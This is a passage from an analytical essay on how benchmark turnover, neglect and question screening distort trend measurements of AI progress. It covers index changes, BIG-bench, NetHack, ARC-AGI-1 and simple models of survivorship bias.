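| IFBench | Aug 2025 | Jun 2026 | 10 | Removed as saturated |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | Aug 2025 | Oct 2026 | 14 | Removed |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Sep 2025 | Jun 2026 | 9 | Newer version took its place |
| τ²-Bench Telecom (customer service) | Sep 2025 | Jun 2026 | 9 | Harder version took its place |
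| GDPval-AA (office work) | Jan 2026 | Oct 2026 | 9 | Removed |
| CritPt | Jan 2026 | Oct 2026 | 9 | Hardest part of version 2 took its place |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Jun 2026 | Sep 2026 | 3 | Newer version took its place |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | Jun 2026 | Sep 2026 | 3 | A different benchmark took its place |

The median stay was nine months, but this understates how long a typical benchmark lasts, because the table includes only benchmarks that left. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, joined the index in January 2026 and remains there in revised form. GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and the scientific coding test SciCode joined before August 2025, when the history starts to list individual changes, and each lasted more than a year.

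Even allowing for this, benchmarks often spent less time in the index than the one to three years that Epoch AI gives for saturation. They tend to be added some time after their release, and some are removed before models have mastered them. GDPval-AA, for example, uses Elo ratings, so it has no maximum score. It had the largest weight in the index in June 2026, at 20%, but had been removed by the end of October.

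Some benchmarks continue to get new scores after they are removed from the index. Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench and GDPval-AA and publishes their results separately, so anyone can continue those series. It has stopped actively reporting MATH-500, AIME 2025, MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench, so new models will have scores on these four only if someone else runs the benchmarks.

Some benchmarks keep their names while their questions change. In the index, Terminal-Bench went from 44 tasks (Terminal-Bench Hard) to 89 (version 2.1) and then 66 (version 4.0), and the latest change also replaced the software that connects the model to the computer. In version 5 of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. It also removed saturated and public questions from AA-Omniscience, added new ones and corrected some that were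 ambiguous or wrong. If a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, these are new benchmarks, and a chart that joins the old and new scores under one name hides the turnover.

### When a whole compilation closes or starts again

When an archive closes, all the benchmarks in it stop being updated there. Meta, which owned Papers With Code, shut it down around 24–25 July 2025, according to *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*, a page on CodeSOTA, a site intended as its successor. The live leaderboards and the API for retrieving their data disappeared. The archived data end at about the same date for mastered and unmastered benchmarks, so the closure itself favoured neither group.

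Rebuilding the archive can reintroduce selection. Niels, who checks the AI agents' results himself, relies on scores from papers. He can therefore extend the series for a benchmark that researchers still report, but not for one that no longer appears in new papers.

Re-basing has a different effect, because the compiler changes the list of benchmarks and calculates new scores but keeps the index's name. The Intelligence Index was re-based in January 2026, with the fall described earlier, and again in October, when Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 with a score of 58. With version 5, Artificial Analysis also launched a separate Progress Index to track capability over time on one continuous scale, which the Intelligence Index cannot do.

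A new list of benchmarks can change the gaps between models as well as their scores. With version 5, the best model's lead over the best open-weights model, which its developer releases for anyone to run, grew from 3 points to 12. Both kinds of model may have been near the maximum score on some of the old benchmarks, which would have hidden a real difference. Another possible reason is that private tests and held-out answers now make up 60% of the index, so a model gains less from training aimed at public questions. The new benchmarks may also cover work on which the leading closed models are especially strong. Determining which explanation is right would require more than the two totals; it would require the same models' scores on each benchmark that was removed or added.

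## What happened to the benchmarks on which AI made little progress?

Neglected benchmarks rarely get a notice like the one Artificial Analysis wrote for GPQA Diamond, so the evidence on neglect comes from usage counts and from a few named benchmarks that someone later revisited.

### How many benchmarks fall out of use

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) made the largest count in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, using a July 2022 copy of Papers With Code, the archive described earlier. They covered 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, with results going back to 2008. Only 1,935 of these, or 51%, had results from three or more different dates. For the rest, the archive held too few results to show any trend.

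For benchmarks with longer records, Ott and colleagues then sorted the curves of best scores by shape. They required at least five entries spread over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks. There are more curves than benchmarks because papers often score the same benchmark in several ways.

| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
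| Long flat stretch, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

The 35% of benchmarks that got stuck in this table can't be taken as the share for all benchmarks. The table covers only 654 benchmarks, or 17% of the total, and the entry requirement removed the ones that matter most here. A curve of best scores gets a new entry only when somebody beats the record, so a curve with five entries has already risen four times. If no later model beat the first one, the curve has a single entry, however many people tried.

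The 35% also includes benchmarks where AI did well alongside benchmarks where it made little progress. Before sorting the curves, Ott and colleagues rescaled each one so that its lowest score became 0 and its highest became 1. A benchmark that went from 10% to 14% and stopped therefore looks the same as one that went from 10% to 98% and stopped. Ott and colleagues say a curve may flatten because methods stopped improving, researchers lost interest, or models reached the ceiling, but we can't tell which from its shape alone.

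The Papers With Code archive also had gaps. To estimate how large they were, Ott and colleagues read a random 365 of the 7,595 papers that introduced or cited 20 randomly chosen datasets. Fourteen reported a new best score, which suggests about 291 such papers in all. The archive had results from 95, or about a third. Because the estimate rests on only 14 papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a little over a half. Some benchmarks that look abandoned in the archive must have had newer results that nobody entered.

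It is also unclear how often people abandon a benchmark because models are failing at it. Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones, all with first results in 2018. The median popular dataset had results in 14 papers and the median unpopular one in two. Of the popular datasets, 35% had their own leaderboard, compared with none of the unpopular ones, and 50% had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with 20%. Publicity and convenience therefore seem to matter, but the comparison did not include difficulty. If people neglect benchmarks for reasons unrelated to progress, the record contains less data, but its average rate of progress isn't biased. The average is biased upward only if people drop stalled benchmarks sooner than improving ones.

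In Baack and colleagues' count of developers' 2025 announcements, described earlier, 89 of the 231 highlighted benchmarks (38.5%) appeared in just one model release. A single appearance doesn't mean that developers tried a benchmark and gave up on it, because a benchmark from late 2025 had little time to appear twice, and one that appeared once that year may have been common the year before. Developers also tend to highlight scores that make a model look good, so a single mention may well mark a benchmark on which that model did unusually well. The figure is good evidence that many benchmarks have very short public records, but weak evidence about how well models did on them.

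### Why a missing result is hard to interpret

A benchmark's best score can stop changing for at least three reasons, and a table that lists only record scores looks the same in each case.

| State | What happened | New entry in a table of best scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Tested without progress | People ran newer models, which did not beat the record | No |
| Not tested | Nobody ran newer models | No |
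| Tested but unpublished | A developer ran newer models and kept the scores private | No |

A table that keeps every result, including disappointing ones, can show which benchmarks people tested without making progress. Even careful studies sometimes lose this information. Ott and colleagues mapped benchmark lifecycles year by year, and put benchmarks that had new results but no new record in the same category as benchmarks that had no results at all. From 2019 onwards, this category included a large number of language benchmarks across many types of task. Recorded progress on them had stopped, but readers can't tell from the map whether anyone was still testing on them.

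Results that developers keep private are the hardest to detect. Baack and colleagues think developers probably run more benchmarks internally than they include in their announcements. Of the 139 releases they studied, 27 highlighted no benchmarks, though the developers had very likely tested those models. As with the missing MMLU scores described earlier, a private score is not necessarily a bad one. Outsiders can obtain a missing score by running the benchmark themselves, but only while the model is still available.

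The cases below include examples of the first two states. Several benchmarks also changed state as models improved or people lost interest.

### The flat tasks in BIG-bench

BIG-bench is a collection of more than 200 language tasks that researchers from many institutions contributed. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) sorted 210 of them by how scores changed as models got larger. On 45 tasks, or 21%, no model did better than guessing. These tasks included sudoku, finding checkmate in one move, multi-step arithmetic, and keeping track of objects that people swap. Two of the paper's authors sorted the tasks together, without a fixed rule for what counted as near-random.

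Some of the failures had more to do with format than with difficulty. Eight of the 13 visual reasoning tasks were flat, as expected of the models of the time, which could only read text. One of the 45 flat tasks was a version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs to be sorted into ten classes. Systems built for images had already scored above 96% on CIFAR-10 by 2015, so one dataset could show the same photographs as a solved problem while another showed little progress on them.

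What happened to the flat tasks next depended largely on whether they got into BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 23 BIG-bench tasks. It took only tasks on which the best model still scored below the average human rater, which would seem to favour flat ones. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the other conditions: a task could have no more than three subtasks and needed at least 103 examples, scores from human raters, and answers that a program could mark by multiple choice or exact match. Most of the 45 flat tasks did not get in, but object tracking and multistep arithmetic did.

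Developers then ran BIG-Bench Hard on one new model after another, so those two tasks kept getting results. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reported that leading models had passed 90% on the whole set, and that developers had therefore dropped it from their latest evaluation reports. Less than three years earlier, every model had been guessing on those two tasks.

A model could average above 90% without having mastered every task. If it scored 50% on one task and 92% on the other 22, its average would be just over 90%. Kazemi and colleagues report near-perfect scores on many of the tasks, so there may have been exceptions. They wrote a harder replacement for each of the 23 tasks and revised it until two reference models both scored below 70%. The best model then averaged 44.8%, using an average that gives extra weight to the lowest-scoring tasks. The object-tracking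 series ended at a high score, and its replacement, a puzzle in which dancers keep swapping partners, began a new series at a low score.

People still run the old questions for other purposes. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) used all 6,511 questions of BIG-Bench Hard, including those on object tracking, to study methods for estimating whether a model's answer is right. Results like these can help extend the series, but anyone compiling a dataset from model announcements alone will miss them.

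The tasks left out of BIG-Bench Hard are much less well documented. Akhtar and colleagues considered BIG-bench for their study of saturation but excluded it because they could not find sufficiently up-to-date leaderboard data. For checkmate in one, sudoku and most of the other flat tasks, the shared record effectively ends around 2022. Current models are so much stronger that many of these tasks would probably be easy for them. That is a reasonable guess, but a trend dataset cannot include it as a measurement.

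### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's list from 2017

In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, tried to record progress across all of AI research, but a notice on the project's page says it has not been active since that year. The page, *AI Progress Measurement (Archived)* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), lists 1,745 results on 135 measures. It marks 66 of the measures as solved, 30 as not solved and 39 with a question mark.

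The 30 unsolved entries include 11 Atari video games, five school science exams, five translation tests and the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs. Two more come from Card2Code, in which a program writes the code for a trading card from the card's description. A reader who took the list at face value would think AI still cannot do any of these things.

Later work made at least some of the entries out of date. LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, was unsolved in 2017 and became a common test of language models. Among the Atari games, Pitfall!, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge were notoriously hard because a player can go a long time without scoring a point. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human reference score on all 57 games in the usual set, including these three. However, Agent57 was built specifically for Atari games, so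 its results are weak evidence of how well today's general models would play.

The list has no later scores for Card2Code, and newer coding benchmarks have long since replaced it. Current models write much of the software at leading AI companies, so it would be surprising if they did badly on it, but only a test could confirm this. Such an entry should be labelled "not tested since 2017" rather than "not solved", which was known to be true only when Eckersley and Nasser wrote the list.

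In addition, 34 of the list's 58 problems had no measure at all, so they could not be retested. These include how to avoid unwanted side effects and how to explore an environment safely. Progress on such problems cannot appear in a trend dataset until somebody writes benchmarks for them.

### NetHack

NetHack is an example of a benchmark that people kept testing AI on despite poor results. It is an old computer game in which the player explores a dungeon of more than 50 levels. The dungeon is different each time, a game can take tens of thousands of moves, and death is permanent. Researchers turned it into a test environment for AI in 2020. It later became one of six games in *BALROG*, a benchmark for language models. *BALROG* describes NetHack as a game that may take years to master. Epoch AI tracks BALROG in its collection.

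BALROG's score is an estimate, based on records of human games, of how often a player who has reached the same deepest level and highest experience rank as the model goes on to win. A score of 20% therefore means an estimated one in five such players would win, not that the model got through a fifth of the game. Most human players who have only reached the first few levels still lose, so a model can improve a lot while its score stays close to zero.

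*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) tested 14 models. When GPT-5 chose basic game actions one by one, it scored 1.8% and reached level 1.5 on average. When it could use code-based skills that combine many actions, it averaged 4.6% and level 5.7. GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller model from the same company, scored 2.9% with the skills, more than GPT-5 did without them. When scores are this low, changing how a model controls the game can matter more than changing the model, so a chart that mixed the two setups could show progress or decline where there was none.

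The cost of these tests may be one reason for the neglect, since few developers will want to spend a lot to publish a score of 2%. A single game with basic actions used almost 14 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and cost about $50. Because of the cost, the researchers played 32 games with GPT-5 in each setup instead of the 64 they played with other models.

Newer models have begun to do better. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best game on BALROG's public leaderboard scored 20.6%, the highest of five by GPT-6 Astra. Fox and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 a log of everything that had happened, which it could search by writing code, and its best first game scored 25.7%. They also let the model play five games in a row in the same dungeon and keep its log between them, and the best score rose to 40.8%.

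These numbers come from the best games, while the GPT-5 figures are averages, so the rise from 1.8% to 40.8% greatly exaggerates the progress. Fox and colleagues say that all the systems they tested were weak on average in their first game. The best score in each five-game run averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. AI has made real progress on NetHack, but that progress is far from complete, and none of these games ended in a win. We know this only because researchers kept running the benchmark through years of low scores.

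### ARC-AGI-1 and the limits of a flat record

Another of the 45 flat tasks, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), is the clearest example of why a flat line does not have to be a permanent limit. François Chollet published it in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and four years later GPT-4o scored only about 5%. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power. By November 2026, the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored 98.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page.

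Akhtar and colleagues use ARC-AGI-1 as their example of a benchmark on which progress stagnated until a breakthrough in how models work. Removing it from a dataset in 2023 for lack of progress would have left out one of the sharpest rises on any well-known benchmark. Removing a stagnant benchmark can therefore make AI progress look slower than it was.

The 22% of curves with a late burst in Ott and colleagues' data suggest that ARC-AGI-1 isn't a rare exception, although those curves all come from benchmarks that people had kept running. The lists in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* allow another rough check, because they show which tasks first improved with PaLM, a large model that Google introduced in 2022. Before PaLM, 87 tasks had been flat for every model. PaLM did clearly better than guessing on 42 of them, leaving the 45 described above. So one new family of models brought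 the first progress on nearly half of the flat tasks. Those tasks were still far from mastered, and BIG-bench may not be typical of benchmarks in general.

Part of the reason is that a score can stay flat while a model gets better. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* also measured cross-entropy loss on six tasks where smaller models scored about as badly as guessing. This loss falls as a model gives more probability to the right answer. It fell with model size on all six tasks, even where the scores did not change, because the scoring gave no credit for partial improvement. We can't use this result to predict which flat benchmarks will rise next, since scores on all six tasks had already risen sharply with larger models.

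### How much could neglect change the average?

A made-up example shows how neglect could affect a trend dataset. Suppose that of every 100 new benchmarks, 20 gain 20 points a year for three years and then leave the dataset because models have mastered them. Scores on the other 80 never change. We measure progress as the average yearly gain in points across the benchmarks in the dataset.

| How the compiler treats the benchmarks | Average gain per year |
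|---|---|
| Follows all 100 for three years | 4 points |
| Replaces those that have not moved after one year | 8.6 points |
| Shows only those that lasted more than a year | 20 points |

The 4 points are simply 20% of 20. To get the 8.6, count how many years each kind of benchmark spends in the tracked set. For every 100 that enter, the 20 moving ones stay for three years each, or 60 years in total, while the 80 stuck ones stay for one year each, or 80 years in total. At any time, then, 60 out of every 140 benchmarks in the set are moving:

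average gain = 20 × 60 / (60 + 80) ≈ 8.6.

The set takes a few years to reach this mix. If it starts with 100 new benchmarks and the compiler replaces every benchmark that drops out with a new one, the average gain is 4 points in the first year, 7.2 in the second and 9.8 in the third, then settles near 8.6. During those first years the chart shows progress speeding up, although nothing about the models or the new benchmarks has changed. In the last row of the table, the average shows survivorship bias because the stuck benchmarks have disappeared and only the successes are counted.

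The size of the effect depends heavily on these illustrative numbers. If only 20 of every 100 benchmarks never improved, the full record would gain 16 points a year and the tracked set 18.5, a much smaller difference. In BIG-bench, 21% of tasks were flat in 2022, which is closer to this example than to the first, but that figure covers only one collection at one date.

The direction of the effect is uncertain too, because the example assumes that the 80 stuck benchmarks would have stayed stuck. Suppose half of them started to gain 20 points a year after the compiler dropped them. Over three years, the original 20 benchmarks gain 60 points each and these 40 gain 40 points each, which averages 9.3 points a year across all 100. The tracked set still shows 8.6, so it slightly understates progress. In general, dropping benchmarks exaggerates progress only if the dropped ones go on to gain less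 than the ones that stay. In this example, the tracked set matches the average for all 100 if about 43% of the dropped benchmarks start to move, which is plausible given the history of BIG-bench and ARC-AGI-1.

To estimate the effect for a real trend dataset, we would need to know what share of new benchmarks show no early progress, how fast scores rise on the others, and how long each kind stays in the dataset. The dataset's compiler could work out most of this from a good version history. We would also need to know how later models would have scored on the dropped benchmarks, which nobody knows for most of them. We can't estimate this from the cases in this section, since people went back to ARC-AGI-1, NetHack and the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard because they found them interesting. Running current models on a random sample of dropped benchmarks would give a fairer estimate.

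## Can turnover alone make progress look steady?

Turnover can distort a trend even if every benchmark stays in the tracked set until models have mastered it. If compilers keep replacing mastered benchmarks with hard ones, the average score can stay the same however fast models improve. A change in the kind of benchmark tracked can also hide a change in the pace of progress. A benchmark made of questions that models have just failed can show a small gain even if models haven't improved. Each effect depends on particular conditions, and none can explain a rise from near the floor to near the ceiling on a single benchmark.

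### What published simulations have tested

To measure the effect of turnover, we would need to know models' true capabilities, which we know only in a simulation. There, the author sets the capabilities and can compare them with the benchmark results. The published simulations closest to this question had other purposes.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six model developers, an evaluator, customers, funders, a regulator and a media outlet over 40 monthly rounds. Each developer has a level between 0 and 1 in each of six abilities, such as reasoning and coding. Its score on a benchmark is a weighted average of these levels, plus noise. The simulation starts with four benchmarks, and the evaluator adds one every four rounds, or sooner if a top score stalls, until there are 13. In the main runs, the evaluator never retires a benchmark. In an optional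 mode, it draws on a pool of 22 benchmarks and, once 13 are active, retires the most saturated one whenever it adds another.

The simulation therefore includes a form of turnover, but Dave and colleagues use the simulation to study the gap between a model's benchmark score and how well the model serves customers with matching needs. When language models made the developers' decisions, switching from public to private test questions narrowed this gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three. The simulation contains trends in both scores and true abilities, but the paper's main results do not compare them.

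Even the optional mode would show only what happens when benchmarks move to new subjects, not what happens when each one is harder than the last, because the simulated benchmarks are all equally difficult. A new benchmark therefore lowers the average only if it tests abilities that developers lack. With its starting abilities, for example, the strongest developer would score about 50% on the general benchmark but 32% on the one for multi-step work with tools.

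*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests how soon the ECI's method would detect a sudden acceleration, using a simulation in which benchmarks get harder over time. The example settings spread 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years. Model capability and benchmark difficulty rise at the same steady rate until 2027, when capability starts to rise twice as fast. Each model is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and only scores between 5% and 95% count. This cut-off works like turnover, because a benchmark starts to supply data when models score above 5% and stops when they score above 95%.

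With moderate noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months. But when the pace never changed, it reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under some settings. We can't attribute these false positives to turnover, because the paper doesn't compare runs with and without the cut-off, and noise alone could cause them. The paper's listed variations also don't include a change in the slope of new benchmarks, which can do more to hide a change of pace.

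Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, use algebra instead of a simulation to explain why turnover has to continue. They write a model's score as

score = q + ξ + ε / B,

where q is the model's true quality, ξ is a systematic bias such as the effect of leaked answers, ε is random error, and B is the benchmark's validity. B adds up how well each question separates frontier models, so it shrinks as models outgrow a fixed benchmark. If B halves, the variance of the random part quadruples. Esposito and Zhang also assume that the cost of writing a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because few experts can write the hardest ones. Their model explains why compilers need new benchmarks, but does not work out what a chart of the changing set would look like.

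### The average score can stay at 50% at any pace

A simple calculation with invented numbers can fill part of this gap. Suppose benchmarks follow the S-curve described earlier, with a slope of 1. Each enters the tracked set when the best model scores 12% and leaves when the best model scores 88%. The model's capability is 2 units below the benchmark's difficulty at entry and 2 units above it at exit. Suppose also that there are many benchmarks, with evenly spread difficulties. The set then always contains benchmarks at every stage between entry and exit. For each benchmark at 27% there is another at 73%, so the average score stays at 50%.

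| Growth in capability (units a year) | Average score in the tracked set | Years a benchmark stays | Average gain on each benchmark (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 8 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 19 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 | 38 |

A chart of the average score would show the same flat line in all three cases, although models in the last row improve four times as fast as those in the first. Readers can see the pace of improvement only from how long benchmarks last and how quickly scores on each one rise.

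The line is less smooth when the set is small. With eight benchmarks, the average climbs to about 55%, falls to 45% when a new benchmark replaces a mastered one, and climbs again. Deveci and Ataman describe such falls in the scores that developers report, where models do well on a field's existing benchmarks and then score lower on a harder new one. They point out that leaked answers may also have inflated the earlier scores, in which case part of the fall is a correction.

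The result depends on the rules for entry and exit. The table below gives the average score when one rule changes at a time.

| Rules for the tracked set | Growth of 0.5 | Growth of 1 | Growth of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter at 12%, leave at 88% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Enter at 1%, leave at 88% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Enter at 12%, leave after four years whatever the score | 28% | 50% | 73% |
| Enter at 12%, leave at 88%, twice as many new benchmarks each year | 23% | 33% | 41% |

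The second row is closer to the low starting scores that El Filali and Bedar recommend. If authors began following this advice, the average would drift down from 50% to 32%, and readers might think that progress had slowed. In the third row, the average does reflect the pace of progress, because benchmarks leave on a schedule, regardless of their scores. The average in the fourth row also reflects it somewhat. When the supply of benchmarks keeps growing, recent arrivals with low scores make up most of the set, especially if models improve slowly.

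A shortage of new benchmarks has the opposite effect. If the rising costs that Esposito and Zhang describe stopped all new entries for two years, the average would climb from 50% to 72%, even though models' capability would still be growing at the same 1 unit a year.

The steady departure of benchmarks that models have mastered is still evidence that models are improving, even if the average score of the tracked set never moves. If capability did not grow at all, no benchmark would reach 88%, and none would leave.

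### A changing test set beside a fixed one

In a real system, the best evidence comes from running a fixed test alongside the changing one. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs both tests on AI agents that write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The agents rewrote their own code over 15 generations, and the system changed their test set as they improved.

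The changing set had 76 problems. After each generation, if the best agent had solved more than 30% of them, the system retired up to six that every agent in that generation had solved. It replaced them with problems from the same level of difficulty, or from the next level once the best agent had solved 70% of the current level. Li and colleagues also tested selected agents on a fixed set of 244 competition problems, which they did not use to choose or train the agents.

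| Generation | Score on the changing set | Difficulty coefficient | Adjusted score | Score on the fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 1.00 | 0.37 | 12.7% |
| 2 | 61.8% | 1.11 | 0.69 | 38.9% |
| 9 | 32.9% | 2.07 | 0.68 | 11.9% |
| 13 | 29.0% | 3.17 | 0.92 | 40.6% |
| 15 | 30.3% | 3.17 | 0.96 | 45.1% |

The last three agents all scored about 30% on the changing set, close to the threshold above which the set became harder. On the fixed test, their scores ranged from 12% to 45%. The rule for changing the problems seems to have kept scores on the changing set near the threshold, much as the entry and exit rules keep the average at 50% in the invented example. Between generations 2 and 15, the score on the changing set fell by half while the score on the fixed test rose by six points.

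Li and colleagues expected the raw scores to be misleading and tried to correct them. After each change of problems, they reran the best agent on the new set. If its score fell from 39% to 32%, for instance, they concluded that the set had become 1.22 times as hard and raised the difficulty coefficient accordingly. Multiplying a raw score by the coefficient gives the adjusted score in the table.

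The correction only partly worked. By the adjusted score, the generation 9 agent was almost twice as good as the original agent, but it did slightly worse than the original on the fixed test. The system selected agents for their scores on the changing set, so they may have specialised in the kinds of problem it contained. The experiment was run only once, and the language model behind the agents gave unstable answers on borderline problems, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

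Turnover did seem to help the agents improve. The better of the two agents that Li and colleagues tested scored 45.1% on the fixed test in the main run, but only 32.0% in a parallel run whose 76 problems never changed. A changing set of problems can therefore be useful for training agents even when it is a poor measure of their progress.

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) prove a related result in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*. They study benchmarks like those on the Dynabench platform. In each round, developers train a model on the current data, and people then find examples the model gets wrong and add them to the data for the next round. The proof assumes that each new model gets at most a small share, ε, of the current data wrong. They measure true progress as the fall in errors on a separate, fixed population of examples.

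If the starting data are similar enough to that population, a majority vote of the first three models has a true error rate on the order of ε², which is around 1% for an ε of 10%, give or take a constant factor. After three rounds, progress can stall because the hard cases crowd out earlier ones and new models forget what their predecessors learned.

The error rate on the current data is at most ε in every round, whether true errors are still falling or have stopped. A chart of scores on the changing data could therefore look as good during the stall as during the progress before it. Most benchmarks in trend datasets are not meant as training data, so the proof does not show that their scores will stall. Shirali and colleagues do report reaching the same limit in simulations on two popular datasets.

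### Steeper benchmarks can hide a slowdown

Average scores can hide the pace of progress, so another possible measure is how long benchmarks take to saturate. El Filali and Bedar say that early benchmarks such as ImageNet drove progress for years, while the cycle now takes months. But whether benchmark lifetimes are shortening is still an open question, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). Answering it would require a definition, fixed in advance, of a useful benchmark, as well as dated score histories and estimates of uncertainty.

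Even a reliable finding that lifetimes had shortened would not prove that models were improving faster. A benchmark's lifetime also depends on its slope. If a is the slope and g the yearly growth in capability, then between 12% and 88%

years in the set = 4 / (a × g), and average gain = 19 × a × g points a year.

Slope and growth enter both formulas only as a product, so if one doubles while the other halves, the benchmark lasts just as long and its scores rise just as fast.

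Suppose growth halves from 1 unit a year to 0.5, while new benchmarks become twice as steep. The table shows scores on three benchmarks that all start at 12%.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old benchmark, before the slowdown | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| New, steeper benchmark, after the slowdown | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Old benchmark, after the slowdown | 12% | 18% | 27% | 38% | 50% |

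The first two rows are identical, so someone who compared each generation of benchmarks with the last would miss the slowdown. The third row shows it, because an old benchmark still has its original slope and models now take eight years to pass through it instead of four.

Turnover also doesn't fully hide the slowdown while old benchmarks remain in the set. Just after the slowdown, all the benchmarks are old, so the average gain drops from 19 points a year to 9.5. If new benchmarks keep arriving at the same rate, the average gain recovers to about 16 points after four years and 19 after eight. If a compiler replaces the whole set at once, the drop that would reveal the slowdown disappears, because no old benchmark is left to show the slower pace.

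By the same arithmetic, if growth doubles while new benchmarks cover twice the range, scores keep rising at the same rate and the acceleration doesn't show. If growth stays the same while benchmarks become twice as steep, scores rise twice as fast, and progress seems to have accelerated.

Real scores have this ambiguity too. On the S-curve, the logarithm of a score's odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), equals the slope, a, times the difference between capability and difficulty. Its yearly change is therefore a × g, where g is the yearly gain in capability. This product is about 4.4 a year for the rise on ARC-AGI-2 between May 2025 and November 2026, described earlier, and about 1.9 for the rise on MATH, and later MATH-500, between 2021 and 2025. The two series alone can't show whether models improved more than twice as fast in the later period, ARC-AGI-2 has a slope more than twice as steep, or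 developers worked harder on it.

Newer benchmarks could well be steeper, for instance because their tasks have more steps. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If its success rate on each step rises from 90% to 99%, its score rises by nine points on a benchmark of single steps and by 55 points, from 35% to 90%, on a benchmark of ten-step tasks. But a benchmark that mixes short and long tasks covers a wider range of difficulty, so longer tasks do not always make a benchmark steeper.

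For a slowdown to stay hidden, benchmark slopes would have to rise at about the right time and by about the right amount. This seems unlikely to happen by chance, but compilers might cause it unintentionally. Artificial Analysis, for example, has chosen benchmarks partly because they separate frontier models well. If progress slowed and the leading models bunched together, only steep benchmarks would still separate them clearly, so compilers would have a reason to prefer those. A slowdown could therefore lead to steeper slopes, but this argument doesn't show that it has. Even a perfect match could not hide a complete stop in progress, because scores would then stop rising on benchmarks of every slope.

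Indices that link benchmarks estimate slope and capability separately, and whether they can detect such a change depends on further assumptions, discussed below.

### Screening can produce a gain without any growth

In the examples so far, models always improved and only the pace was hard to see. A gain can also appear when models have not improved, if researchers build a benchmark from questions that current models just failed.

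The cause is regression to the mean. An unusually bad result is often partly bad luck, so the next one tends to be better. This effect is behind shash42's objection to screened benchmarks, and a simple calculation shows how large it can be.

Suppose an author tests draft questions on three equally capable models and keeps only those that all three fail. A question with a success chance of p survives with probability (1 − p)³. A hard question with a 10% chance therefore survives 73% of the time, and one with a 50% chance survives 12.5% of the time. If success chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the models' errors are otherwise independent, the average success chance on the surviving questions is

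∫ p(1 − p)³ dp / ∫ (1 − p)³ dp = (1/20) / (1/4) = 20%,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The three models have a recorded score of 0%, because they failed every question that the author kept. A fourth model of exactly the same ability can expect to score 20%. If a new benchmark made this way replaces the old one every year, a first gain of 20 points recurs for ever, with no growth in capability.

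A stricter screen makes the effect smaller. With k models instead of three, the expected score is 1/(k + 2), so it falls to 10% with eight models. The expected score also depends on the draft questions.

| Success chances on the draft questions | Score on the whole draft | Share of questions kept | New model's score on those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 50% | 25% | 20% |
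| Mostly close to 0 or 1 | 50% | 44% | 3% |
| Mostly low | 10% | 75% | 8% |

The last two rows use beta distributions, a standard way to model probabilities. The second row's parameters are 0.1 and 0.1, so models nearly always succeed or nearly always fail on a given question, and luck plays little part. The third row's parameters are 1 and 9, which make the draft so hard already that screening changes little. This row is probably closest to a benchmark that specialists write to be difficult.

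The calculation also assumes that models fail independently, given a question's difficulty. But models with similar training often share the same gaps. A fourth model with those gaps will tend to fail the same questions, which shrinks the false gain. If all four models always make the same errors, the fourth scores zero.

Screening also tends to keep questions whose official answers are wrong, which reduces the gain further. If 10% of the draft questions have a wrong official answer that no model ever gives, the faulty share grows to 31% after the screen. The fourth model then scores 14% instead of 20%, and no model that answers correctly can score above 69%. Shirali and colleagues prove a similar result for their dynamic benchmarks, where the data concentrate on mislabelled examples if some labels are wrong.

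There is some indirect evidence that screening speeds up later gains. Shirali and colleagues cite earlier research in which datasets filtered against a particular model were prone to bias or saturated faster than ordinary ones. We would expect faster saturation if some of the kept questions were easier than they looked, but that research used older datasets and does not measure the size of the effect in current benchmarks.

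An author can remove part of the false gain by rerunning the screening models on the finished benchmark and publishing the new scores in place of the zeros. This corrects for chance failures, which differ between runs. But a model may also fail a question every time because of a quirk that an equally capable model lacks, and rerunning it does not correct for that. A model of similar ability that took no part in the screening gives a fairer baseline.

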